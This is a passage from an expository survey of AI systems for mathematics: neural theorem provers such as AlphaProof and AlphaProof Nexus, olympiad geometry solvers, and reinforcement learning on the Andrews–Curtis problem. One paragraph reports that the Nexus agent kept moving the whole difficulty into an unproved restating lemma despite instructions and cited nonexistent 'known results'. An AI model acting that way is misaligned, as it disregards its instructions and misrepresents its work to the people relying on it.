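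E and Vampire, two provers that specialists had refined for decades, still did much better than rlCoP, each solving more than 2,900 of the test problems with a limit of three seconds. The comparison favours them, because such provers had already solved every problem in the set. rlCoP also relied partly on expert design, since people chose the features it used to describe a position, such as the number of open goals and the size of the largest.

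HyperTree Proof Search replaced the features and the fixed list of moves with a language model of 600 million parameters that reads a goal and writes a tactic. Lample and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human proofs, then kept training it on the proofs it found. In Metamath, a minimal formal system whose only rule is substitution, the further training raised the success rate on unseen theorems from 61.2% to 72.4%, with 32 attempts per theorem. In Lean, the system solved 41% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school and olympiad problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

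They also built a small system called Equations, in which a program generated random theorems along with their proofs. The model learned to prove all of these. They then tested it on 160 identities of the kind found in mathematics books, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh³(x) − 3cosh(x). With its training frozen, it never proved more than 36% of them. When it could learn from its own searches, it proved 91.3% after a similar number of attempts, and one of the proofs had 117 steps. Because the model practised on the identities themselves, the 91.3% measures how far a prover can get by practising on the problems it has to solve, not how well it would do on new ones. AlphaProof later practised on the problems it had to solve too.

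Newer systems have surpassed these scores. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on a public Lean proving service, reports 670 of 672 problems solved on PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean agents that each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.

It is also doubtful how much of the early gains came from the Monte Carlo method in particular. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on miniF2F while keeping the language model fixed. In Lean, a single attempt solved 49.4% of the problems and Monte Carlo tree search solved 57.4%. In Isabelle, another proof assistant, the figures were 42.2% and 61.8%, but a simpler method that always expands the highest-scoring position reached 65.1%. Both kinds of search could make up to 512 expansions per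 problem, so part of their advantage over a single attempt comes from more computing. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Applications to Neural Theorem Proving* (LaBelle, 2024) also kept the model fixed and tried several search methods on theorems from Lean's library. Across all trials, the searches found proofs for about 55.0% of the theorems, compared with a published 51.2% for the same model.

### AlphaProof and practice on the target problem

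AlphaProof uses the same components with a larger model and far more training. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of open problems stated in Lean, describes a slightly updated version with 3 billion parameters, five times as many as Lample and colleagues used.

People have written relatively few formal proofs, so practice problems were scarce. To create more, Google DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements, as *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove statements from this collection, and it trained on each verified proof. The translations did not all have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and a proof or disproof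 of it is still a correct example to learn from.

In July 2024 the team tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the six problems into Lean. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

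AlphaProof kept training during the contest. For each problem it generated variations, searched for proofs of them, learned from the proofs it found, and continued until it could solve the original. The variations help because a program that learns from successful proofs has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard problem fails. A variation might fix one of the variables, add an assumption or weaken the conclusion, and some variations will be easy enough to prove. Learning from those proofs improves the policy at the kind of step the original problem needs. Mathematicians who are stuck do something similar when they work through special cases. An expert advising them will often suggest which cases to try, but AlphaProof found useful ones without such advice.

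The two programs took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours for all six. The score compares what the programs and the students eventually proved, without accounting for this difference in time, so it is a poor measure of efficiency.

Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, called one of the program's constructions non-obvious and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Here a learned policy supplied an auxiliary object, though the search treats it as one more tactic.

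### AlphaProof Nexus

Olympiad problems have short, known solutions. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) moved on to open problems. They used AlphaProof Nexus, in which a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes and revises a whole Lean file, and AlphaProof is only one of its tools.

The file begins with the theorem and the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. In agent A, the basic version, the language model edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment with lessons from the session and starts another from there. Agent B can also send the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

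Agent C keeps a shared pool of unfinished drafts. A cheaper model repeatedly ranks seven drafts at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are, and the system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess. It then uses a close variant of the selection formula above to choose which draft to develop further. The draft's rating replaces Q, and drafts with few visits get a bonus. Each node in the search is now a plan for an entire proof. Agent D combines the pool with AlphaProof.

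Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 open problems by Paul Erdős that were then stated in Lean in the Formal Conjectures collection. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. One of those two asks for a fairly dense infinite set of positive integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. The agent built such a set from widely spaced blocks of numbers.

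Problem 125, another of the nine, shows how the parts work together. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, that is, whether their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level for all large N. In one recorded run, the language model guessed that the answer was no and split the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three. The fourth contained most of the difficulty, so the model broke it into smaller statements. One was that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 do, and another was about the gaps between the sums at such places. AlphaProof then proved the rest.

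Agent D also attempted 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and proved 44 of them. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems, one of which had been open for about 15 years.

To find out which components mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems. Agent A, which has no search tree, no pool of drafts and no access to AlphaProof, solved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the others in the detailed comparison. Agents A and B performed about equally well on four of the six problems compared, and B was more efficient on the other two. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor agent A with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

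Success therefore required a strong language model but not the specialised tree search. The design limits this conclusion in two ways. AlphaProof ran on a small budget and without its training on variations, so the result does not show what it could have done with three days per problem. The team also chose the nine problems because agent D had solved them, and did not run the simpler agents on the other 344, so the comparison can't show which agent would solve the most problems overall.

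A successful run cost a few hundred dollars, excluding AlphaProof's computing, which Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate at about $60 per problem. The cost per solved problem is much higher if we include the failed runs. If each of the 353 runs had cost as much as a successful one, it would be about 39 times as high, or around ten thousand dollars.

The agent often failed by moving the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then leaving that lemma unproved. It did this even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it relied on "known results" that did not exist. Lean would not accept any of these drafts as a proof, but they show that the agent could not always find a useful way to break a problem down.

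Later systems have continued the move away from specialised provers. *Eureka* used an open-weight language model with no training for the task. *h1* (2026) describes another prover and compares it with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the nine Erdős problems. That prover solved five, but all its attempts at problem 125 ran into Lean's time limits.

### The library, the definitions and the statement

In all these systems, learned guidance has taken over choosing the next step. In rlCoP a step was a single inference from a fixed list. In AlphaProof it was a tactic that could contain a new object, and in AlphaProof Nexus it can be a lemma or a plan for the whole proof. As the steps have grown, the programs have come to supply more of the auxiliary objects and direction that experts used to provide.

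The mathematical surroundings of the search are still largely human. Every Lean prover described here draws on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written over many years. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes are concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems tend to split into manageable parts. Their agent can add definitions and lemmas inside a proof, but problems that need extensive new theory remain out of its reach. (Some research systems do build up theorem libraries of their own.)

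People also usually supply the statement to be proved, though this is starting to change. For the integer sequences, Gemini translated the questions into Lean. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence, and people later reviewed the solved cases. For a problem in optimisation, the team left the step sizes of an algorithm open, and the agent chose them and proved that they made the algorithm converge faster than previously known. The agent also proved a conjecture in graph theory that a computer program called Graffiti had proposed in 1996.

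Deciding what a question means has been harder to automate. The original wording of problem 125 used only the word "density". The agent first found a proof for one reading, and solved the intended problem only after the statement was corrected to "lower density". Another ambiguous question, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, was whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not prove that version directly. A numerical search then produced a likely counterexample, the team wrote a new Lean statement to test whether it worked, and the agent proved that it did.

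## Geometry: a test of choosing auxiliary constructions

A second program, not AlphaProof, handled the geometry problem of the 2024 olympiad. Hubert and colleagues explain that Lean's library had gaps in school geometry, such as incircles and congruence, which made many problems impractical even to state. Programs for olympiad geometry therefore use small specialized languages. These can express far less than Lean, but they make it easier to study the choice of constructions separately from routine deduction. A Lean tactic can mix routine deduction with the invention of a new object. In the geometry languages, a program can do all the deduction automatically, usually within minutes, and only has to choose which points to add to the figure.

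### The deduction engine

AlphaGeometry's engine stores facts about a figure, such as "AB = CD" or "A, B and C lie on a line", and applies a fixed list of geometric rules to derive more. A second part of the engine does algebra, representing each line by its direction, which is its angle to the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. The angle between two lines is then the difference of their directions, so an equation between angles is linear. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too. For example, AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine solves these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear systems. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it concludes that b = d, since both are half of a + c.

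The two parts take turns until neither finds a new fact. All the facts found form the *deduction closure*, which, according to Trinh and colleagues, takes between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute. If the goal is not in the closure, more deduction cannot help, so the language model proposes a construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram", and the engine computes the larger closure. This loop repeats up to 16 times.

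The theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point makes a good example. Let H be the point with BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB. We want to show that AH ⊥ BC. The engine cannot prove this from the four points A, B, C and H, so we add D, where BH meets AC, and E, where CH meets AB. The angles ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on a circle. The angles BDC and BEC are right angles too, so B, C, D and E lie on another. Points on a circle see the same chord at the same angle. On the first circle, A and E both see the chord HD, which gives

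dir(AH) − dir(AC) = dir(CE) − dir(DE).

On the second circle, E and B both see the chord CD, which gives

dir(CE) − dir(DE) = dir(BC) − dir(BH).

The right side of the first equation is the left side of the second, so dir(AH) − dir(AC) = dir(BC) − dir(BH). Rearranging gives dir(AH) − dir(BC) = dir(AC) − dir(BH). The right side is 90° by assumption, so AH ⊥ BC. Every step after adding D and E is routine.

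### Training data from random figures

Trinh and colleagues use the same theorem to explain how they made training data without human proofs. A program draws a random figure by applying one construction after another. Suppose the figure contains A, B, C, H, D, E and some other points. The engine computes the closure, which includes AH ⊥ BC. The program can trace each fact back through the earlier facts the engine used, to the starting assumptions. It keeps only the assumptions that AH ⊥ BC depends on, which leaves a theorem and its proof.

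The proof uses D and E, but the statement needs only A, B, C and H, so the program moves the construction of D and E from the statement to the proof. A language model that learns to write the proof from the statement has to learn to produce D and E. This works because the program starts with the points and looks for theorems they help prove, so it never has to solve the harder problem of finding useful points for a given theorem.

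Some of the traced points may be unnecessary, because the engine could have reached the conclusion without them. To remove them, the program tries deleting each subset of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine to see whether the theorem still follows. The whole process ran on 100,000 processors for three days. About 9 million of the 100 million resulting theorems needed at least one auxiliary point, and none of the 100 million was a problem from the test set.

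The data contained some fairly complex theorems that geometers already knew. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the list of constructions used to draw the figures, which includes ready-made steps such as "take the centroid" and "take the excentre". Although the model saw no human proofs, it learned from figures built with concepts that people had found worth naming.

### Thirty olympiad problems

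The test set consists of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve about 26 problems. AlphaGeometry's count should probably be 24 rather than 25, because *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* found an error in one of its proofs. That proof, for a problem from 2020, assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

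The engine solved 14 problems without any added points, so only the other 16 test the choice of constructions. It solved 4 of these with points chosen by the human-written rules and 11 with points chosen by the learned model, or 10 without the faulty proof. Trinh and colleagues ran the human-written rules in 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half to match the model's computing resources. With the same engine, the learned model chose points much better than these particular rules did.

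The model trained first on all 100 million proofs, most of which contain only deduction, and then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. Without the first stage, the system solved 21 problems. Training on deduction-only proofs seems to help the model choose points that the engine can use. On a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, the gap between the human-written rules and AlphaGeometry was much smaller: the rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%.

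The algebraic methods, which give no readable proof, need no extra points. One of them, Wu's method, solved 10 of the 30 problems in the tests by Trinh and colleagues. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reported that it solved 15 alone and 27 when combined with AlphaGeometry. As with the pigeons and holes, a change of representation can remove the need for an auxiliary object.

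### AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry

The next version of AlphaGeometry improved every part of the system. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested it on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, split into 50 problems. It solved 42, compared with 16 for its engine alone, 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

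The language now covered 88% of the problems, up from 66%, partly because it could describe moving points. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. Several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved. The engine also became more than 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it could not solve alone, it ran for 3.4 seconds on average, down from almost 20 minutes.

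The new engine could also handle two names for the same point. To prove that the intersection X of two lines a and b lies on a circle, it is often easier to define X′ as an intersection of a with the circle, prove that X′ lies on b, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point. The first engine required all points to be distinct, so it could not have found this proof whichever points were added. The new language model could propose X′ only because people had changed the engine.

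The model solved only two of 26 problems that needed auxiliary points when it gave its single most likely answer without a search. It solved nine with 32 varied samples per request, still without a tree search. The other solutions came from trying many constructions and testing them with the fast engine.

Some of the constructions surprised experts. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or contradiction for one problem from the 2009 olympiad shortlist. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it with angles and ratios after adding 13 points, many of them centres of circles that a person would have little reason to draw.

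TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, relied more on existing problems than AlphaGeometry, which drew its figures at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. TongGeometry generated 6.7 billion problems that require auxiliary constructions, 4.1 billion of them symmetric. Statistics from 196 olympiad problems guided this process (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024, preprint). The team then trained one language model to suggest constructions and another to estimate how many steps remained.

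TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in the original test set, each within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Its engine alone solved 18, adding the first model raised this to 28, and adding the second solved the last two, which were the hardest in the set. On another 225 problems, the full system solved 183 and AlphaGeometry 102. This comparison is less independent because the team took the problems from the same pool that had supplied the guiding statistics, though none were in the training data. The models still tended to fail when a proof needed several related points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because long sequences of constructions are rare in the data.

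TongGeometry also produced problem statements with proofs, but people picked out the few that were good enough for competitions. A 2023 IMO gold medallist and a student member of the Chinese national team reviewed a batch of its output, and the team submitted ten problems to competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a Beijing contest that helps select the national team, and two reached the shortlist of an American olympiad.

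### Points placed at random

In December 2025, a group from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how much of this success depended on the learned models. Their system, HAGeo, has no neural network. It adds as many as six points to the figure, runs a faster version of AlphaGeometry's engine, and starts again with different points if the engine finds no proof.

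The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. When the program chose constructions at random, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 25, matching the score originally reported for AlphaGeometry.

A slightly less random version solved 28. The engine assigns coordinates to every point because it has to check conditions such as "A, B and C do not lie on a line". HAGeo uses these coordinates to look for coincidences. Two lines nearly always cross, but if three lines cross at the same point, there is probably a reason. The program therefore prefers points where at least three lines or circles meet. It also looks for midpoints, reflections of one point through another and feet of perpendiculars that happen to lie on another line or circle, and it adds some random constructions.

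The rough size of the search helps explain why random placement does so well. Ten points have 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point through another, and 360 feet of perpendiculars from one point to the line through two others. That makes about 500 candidates, not counting the intersections and circles that are also allowed or the options that each new point creates. In 4,096 attempts with six points each, a random search would try each candidate about 50 times. It would cover up to half of the roughly 120,000 pairs of candidates, but fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 20 million triples. Random placement should therefore work well when one or two points are enough and quickly get worse when more are needed.

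Results on a harder test fit this pattern. The HAGeo team collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The random version and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
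| 5–7 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

With four times as many attempts, the random version's total rose to 218 problems solved and HAGeo's to 287, but HAGeo still solved only 9 of the 65 hardest. The search for coincidences helped most at medium difficulty, where it more than doubled the number of problems solved. The comparison is well controlled because only the choice of points differed.

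The comparison with AlphaGeometry is much less fair. To fit the same 64-core machine and time limit, the HAGeo team ran it with a beam of 16 positions instead of 512. AlphaGeometry also used its original engine, which averaged 43 seconds on the first set of problems, while HAGeo's averaged under 2. Because the table compares complete systems, AlphaGeometry's low score doesn't mean that its language model chose points worse than chance.

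Comparing the systems on the original 30 problems gives a better idea of what learning contributed.

| System | Engine alone | With added points |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 18 with human-written rules, 25 with a learned model |
| HAGeo | 15 | 25 at random, 28 with coincidences |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | 30 with learned models |
| TongGeometry | 18 | 30 with learned models |

About half the problems need added points. On a fast engine, random placement solved 10 of HAGeo's remaining 15 problems, and looking for coincidences solved 13. Learned models were therefore clearly needed for only a few problems in this test set. The original result still holds for a slow engine, where the learned model chose points much better than a fixed set of human rules. But a faster engine could make up for most of that difference by testing more guesses, even if they were worse.

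HAGeo's success also weakens one argument for machine creativity. Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry's solutions, and give as an example a 2024 olympiad problem about a triangle ABC with incentre I, where K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 30 seconds by adding one point, E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BI. E also lies on the line KL. Because BI bisects the angle at B, the reflection of A in BI lies on the line BC. E is the midpoint of A and its reflection, and KL contains the midpoint of every segment from A to the line BC. A program that looks for perpendiculars whose feet land on other lines could therefore find E without any information about how the proof would use it. HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds.

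Learning has more room to help on harder problems. Random placement and HAGeo solved few of these, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 difficult shortlist problems, some of which need many added points. The problem sets differ, so the scores don't show how large its advantage is. Measuring that would require testing a learned model and random placement on the same hard problems, with the same fast engine, menu and number of attempts. None of these teams reports such a test.

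### A menu that people wrote

All these systems choose from constructions that people have defined. One such construction is "add the midpoint of two existing points", where the program only chooses the two points. AlphaGeometry's language can also define a point by two conditions, such as lying on a given line and at a given distance from another point. This allows a huge number of points, but the kinds of condition are fixed. *Newclid* (2024), which presents a rewritten version of AlphaGeometry, notes that two text files and some additional code define the basis for the engine's deductions. The more recent *Euclid-Omni* still builds its training problems by sampling 8 to 10 steps from a library of construction rules. Liu describes such systems as searching a narrow space fixed in advance, with the learned model pruning the search tree.

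The fixed menu limits which problems AlphaGeometry 2 can solve. It failed on two problems, from 2018 and 2023, that people usually solve with more advanced techniques such as inversion, which is not on the menu. Inversion with centre O moves each point P to a point P′ on the same ray from O, so that OP × OP′ is always the same number. This turns some circles into straight lines, which are easier to work with. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that such problems can be solved without these techniques, but the solutions are longer and need more auxiliary points. Inversion works like a supermove here, because one decision replaces many separate constructions.

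A more flexible agent, InternGeometry, solved both problems. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built it from a general language model and describe it in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*. At each of up to 200 steps, it can add a construction or propose a claim for the engine to check. It solved 44 of the 50 olympiad problems, with up to 256 attempts at each. When it could only add constructions, it solved 35. An engine that already deduces everything should gain little from extra claims, so their main use was presumably to give the model more information about the figure before it chose the next point.

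For the 2018 problem, the agent added a point T on a diagonal of a quadrilateral, the intersection of two circles, and the reflections of T in the four sides, then finished with ordinary angle chasing. It did not use inversion, and Zhao and colleagues say that its solution differs fundamentally from human ones. They trained the agent on only 13,000 geometry examples, but it started from a language model with general mathematical skills, and more than half of the examples came from existing problems. They also extended the engine themselves to support duplicate points and theorems such as Menelaus's, which relates the ratios in which a line cuts the sides of a triangle.

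For most olympiad geometry problems, machines can therefore replace the expert who decides where to put the next point. Developers still decide what kinds of points and deductions to allow. A program might find a new family of constructions by searching its successful proofs for repeated groups of steps, but none of these systems does this.

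## Inventing moves: experiments on the Andrews–Curtis problem

A team around Sergei Gukov at the California Institute of Technology has looked for repeated steps in successful solutions in another field, group theory. Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, trained a program on the Andrews–Curtis problem, picked out sequences of moves from its solutions, and gave these back to the program as single moves. The problem suits such an experiment because it has only a dozen elementary moves and anyone can check a solution by replaying it, yet people and computers have failed for decades to solve some very small cases.

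### Two relators and three moves

We can write words with the letters x and y and their inverses x⁻¹ and y⁻¹. A letter next to its own inverse cancels, so xyy⁻¹ is the same word as x. If we set two words equal to 1, the empty word, those two words are called *relators*. The relators and the *generators* x and y together form a *presentation* of a group. If the relators force every word to equal 1, the group has only one element and is called the *trivial group*. Its simplest presentation has the relators x and y.

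AK(3), from a family that Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby introduced in 1985, is a less obvious presentation of the trivial group. As equations, its relators are

xyx = yxy and x³ = y⁴.

Moving everything to one side gives the words xyxy⁻¹x⁻¹y⁻¹ and x³y⁻⁴, with 13 letters in total. A short argument shows that the equations force x and y to equal 1. The word x³ commutes with x and, because it equals y⁴, also with y, so it commutes with xy. The first equation says that (xy)x = y(xy), and using it three times gives (xy)x³ = y³(xy). We can move x³ to the front of the left side and cancel xy, which leaves x³ = y³. But x³ is also y⁴, so y = 1. The first equation then becomes x² = x, so x = 1.

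The Andrews–Curtis problem asks for something stricter. We have to turn the two relators into x and y using only three kinds of move:

1. Replace a relator by its inverse.
2. Multiply one relator by the other.
3. Conjugate a relator r, which means replacing it by grg⁻¹, where g is a generator or its inverse.

For example, suppose the relators are xy and y. Inverting the second gives y⁻¹, multiplying the first by y⁻¹ gives x, and inverting the second again restores y. In 1965 James Andrews and Morton Curtis conjectured that such moves always suffice for a presentation of the trivial group with equally many generators and relators.

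Nobody has found a sequence of moves that works for AK(3). The argument above doesn't give one, because it derives new equations while keeping the old ones. The Andrews–Curtis problem always has two relators, so every new relator replaces an old one.

Shehper and colleagues used a slightly different list of moves with the same effect. Their program can multiply either relator by the other or by the other's inverse, which gives four moves, and conjugate either relator by any of the four letters, which gives eight more. With 12 moves, there are 12²⁰ sequences of length 20, or about 4 × 10²¹. Many of them lead to the same presentation, so a program can save work by recording the presentations it has already reached, but trying every sequence is still infeasible.

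Twenty moves may also be far too few. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak found solvable presentations that need superexponentially many moves. If the relators of such a presentation have k letters in total, a solution needs roughly Δ(⌊log₂ k⌋) moves or more, where Δ(0) = 2 and Δ(j) = 2 to the power Δ(j − 1). This bound is 65,536 for k = 13 and 2 to the power 65,536 for k = 16. It doesn't apply to AK(3), which is not one of their presentations. But the searches before 2025 that Shehper and colleagues review had found only solutions with fewer than 1,000 moves, so their failure on AK(3) is weak evidence that it has no solution. One of the most thorough searches, by Panteleev and Ushakov in 2019, ruled out every solution in which the relators stay within 20 letters.

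As with proofs in general, a search can find a solution but can't show that none exists. Disproving the conjecture would therefore take a theoretical argument that some presentation can't be reduced to the trivial one. A proof of the conjecture would have to cover infinitely many presentations.

### What a new move costs

Suppose a solution takes 20 moves, and adding one supermove to the list shortens it to five. The program now has 13 choices at each step, so there are 13⁵ = 371,293 sequences to try, about 10¹⁶ times fewer than before.

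Usually nobody knows in advance which supermove will help. If we add 1,000 of them to get the same five-step solution, the program has 1,012 choices at each step and about 10¹⁵ sequences to try. That is still far fewer than the 4 × 10²¹ sequences without supermoves, but almost three billion times as many as with only the right supermove. Adding one supermove that doesn't shorten the 20-step solution makes the search about five times larger, because 13²⁰ is about five times 12²⁰.

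In general, going from b choices and d steps to B choices and D steps makes the search smaller if Bᴰ < bᵈ, or equivalently if

log B / log b < d / D.

New moves make the search smaller if they shorten the path enough to offset the extra choices at each step. In the example, the path becomes four times shorter, so the new moves help as long as the list has fewer than 12⁴ = 20,736 moves. A learned policy can reduce the work of searching a long list by ignoring most of it, but it first has to learn which moves to ignore.

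### Supermoves from the program's own solutions

Shehper and colleagues tested their methods on 1,190 presentations from a family by Charles Miller and Paul Schupp. Each has the relators

x⁻¹yⁿx = yⁿ⁺¹ and x = w,

where n is at most 7 and w is a word of at most seven letters in which the exponents of x add up to zero. One member of the family is equivalent to AK(3), which means that a sequence of moves turns one into the other.

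Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before longer ones, solved 278 of the 1,190. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation it has found so far, solved 533. Each could visit up to a million presentations per problem.

The team also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose moves. The program received 1,000 points for a solution and lost up to 10 points for each move that didn't produce one, with the smallest losses when the presentation was very short. With a limit of 200 moves per attempt, the best version solved 431 presentations, all of which greedy search had also solved. When the team raised the limit in stages from 200 to 1,200, the program solved two that greedy search had missed. After the team removed moves that had no effect, these solutions had 195 and 381 moves. The presentations started with 17 and 19 letters and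 grew to 29 and 30 before they shrank. Greedy search is bad at finding such solutions because it always tries shorter presentations first.

To find supermoves, the team took sequences of moves that often occurred in the program's solutions and added them to its list of moves. Including some very rare sequences as well as common ones helped, as did adding several supermoves at once early in training and letting the program drop moves later. Performance fell considerably if the team added too few at the start or too many over the whole run. Shehper and colleagues call the improvement "rather modest" even with the best settings, and give no figures for it.

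They don't explain why rare sequences helped. One likely reason is that most solved problems are easy, so the most common sequences are ones the program already plays reliably. A sequence that appears only in the solution to a hard problem may save more work. The team proposes building supermoves from the hardest problems solved at each stage of training, and sketches a system in which one network solves problems while another changes the list of moves.

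First, they looked at the longest solutions their program had found. In these, the program mostly conjugated one relator repeatedly and occasionally multiplied it by the other. Algebraists know a useful operation that breaks down into this same pattern of elementary moves.

### Substitution

The operation is *substitution*, which Shehper and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by Burns and Macedońska. If one relator is w⁻¹w′, then w = w′, so we should be able to replace w by w′ in the other relator. Suppose the other relator is uwv, where u and v are any words. Elementary moves make the replacement in three stages:

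- Conjugate uwv until it becomes vuw, with w at the end.
- Multiply by w⁻¹w′, which cancels w and leaves vuw′.
- Conjugate again to get uw′v.

In AK(3), for instance, we can rearrange xyx = yxy into xy⁻¹ = y⁻¹x⁻¹yx. The other relator, x³y⁻⁴, contains xy⁻¹ in the middle, and replacing it gives x²y⁻¹x⁻¹yxy⁻³. The replacement takes nine elementary moves: three conjugations to bring xy⁻¹ to the end, two to rotate the first relator into position, one multiplication, and three conjugations to rotate back.

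The new relator has nine letters instead of seven, so AK(3) has grown from 13 letters to 15. No other substitution gives a shorter result, because the two relators share at most two consecutive letters, even if we rotate or invert them. Any solution by substitutions must therefore first make AK(3) longer.

If a program saved these nine moves as a supermove, the supermove would rarely be useful, because the moves make a sensible replacement only when the right letters are in the right places. Another substitution might need five conjugations by x where this one needs three by y⁻¹. Substitution is a family of moves, with parameters that set the number and kind of conjugations to fit the relators. The program's solutions may well have contained many substitutions, but it could not find the general rule by copying fixed sequences.

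In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), from the same group, built substitution into the search. They treat each relator as a ring of letters. A move cuts both rings, joins them into one, and replaces either relator with the result. At least one pair of letters has to cancel at a join, which keeps the number of moves finite. Burns and Macedońska also studied a larger family of moves that solves AK(2), the next smaller case, in two steps instead of 14. But that family contains infinitely many moves at each position, so a program can't list them all.

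For AK(3) there are 42 ways to cut and join the rings, compared with 12 elementary moves. By the formula above, using the longer list makes the search smaller if a substitution replaces more than about 1.5 elementary moves on average, and the one in the example replaced nine. This threshold rises as the relators get longer, because the list grows. The program also treats presentations as the same if they differ only by rotating or inverting relators or swapping their order. AK(3) has 336 such versions, which a search using elementary moves would have to visit separately.

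Sergei Ivanov proved in 2018 that if the Andrews–Curtis conjecture is true, substitutions are enough, so restricting the search to them would not lose solutions.

| Search | Moves | Presentations visited, at most | Solved out of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | elementary | 1,000,000 | 278 |
| Greedy | elementary | 1,000,000 | 533 |
| Greedy | substitutions | 614 | 533 |
| Greedy | substitutions | 10,000 | 604 |
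| Greedy | substitutions | 100,000 | 634 |
| Greedy | substitutions | 1,000,000 | 640 |
| Greedy | substitutions | 10,000,000 | 640 |

With substitutions, greedy search needed to visit only 614 presentations per problem to do what had previously taken a million, a reduction of about 1,600 times. Part of this reduction comes from merging equivalent presentations rather than from the substitutions. Computing time presumably fell by less, since the program has more moves to try at each presentation.

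The family of moves that helped most thus came from the mathematical literature, not from the learning program. Experts recognized its usefulness, restricted it to a finite list and adapted the search to it. Its 1,600-fold saving is far larger than the "rather modest" improvement from learned supermoves, though the comparison is indirect because Shehper and colleagues tried supermoves only in the learning program and never in greedy search.

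### From solved cases to theorems

Substitution also helped turn search results into general theorems. Greedy search with elementary moves had solved every test presentation with n = 1, which encouraged Shehper and colleagues to look for a proof that covers all words w. When n = 1, the first relator means that x⁻¹yx = y², or yx = xy². Substituting xy² for yx moves an x to the left past a y. Similar substitutions move x to the left past y⁻¹ and move every x⁻¹ to the right. After enough of them, the second relator reduces to x = yᵇ for some integer b. Substituting this into the first relator gives y = y², so y = 1 and then x = 1. The same method works for every w, though the number of substitutions varies.

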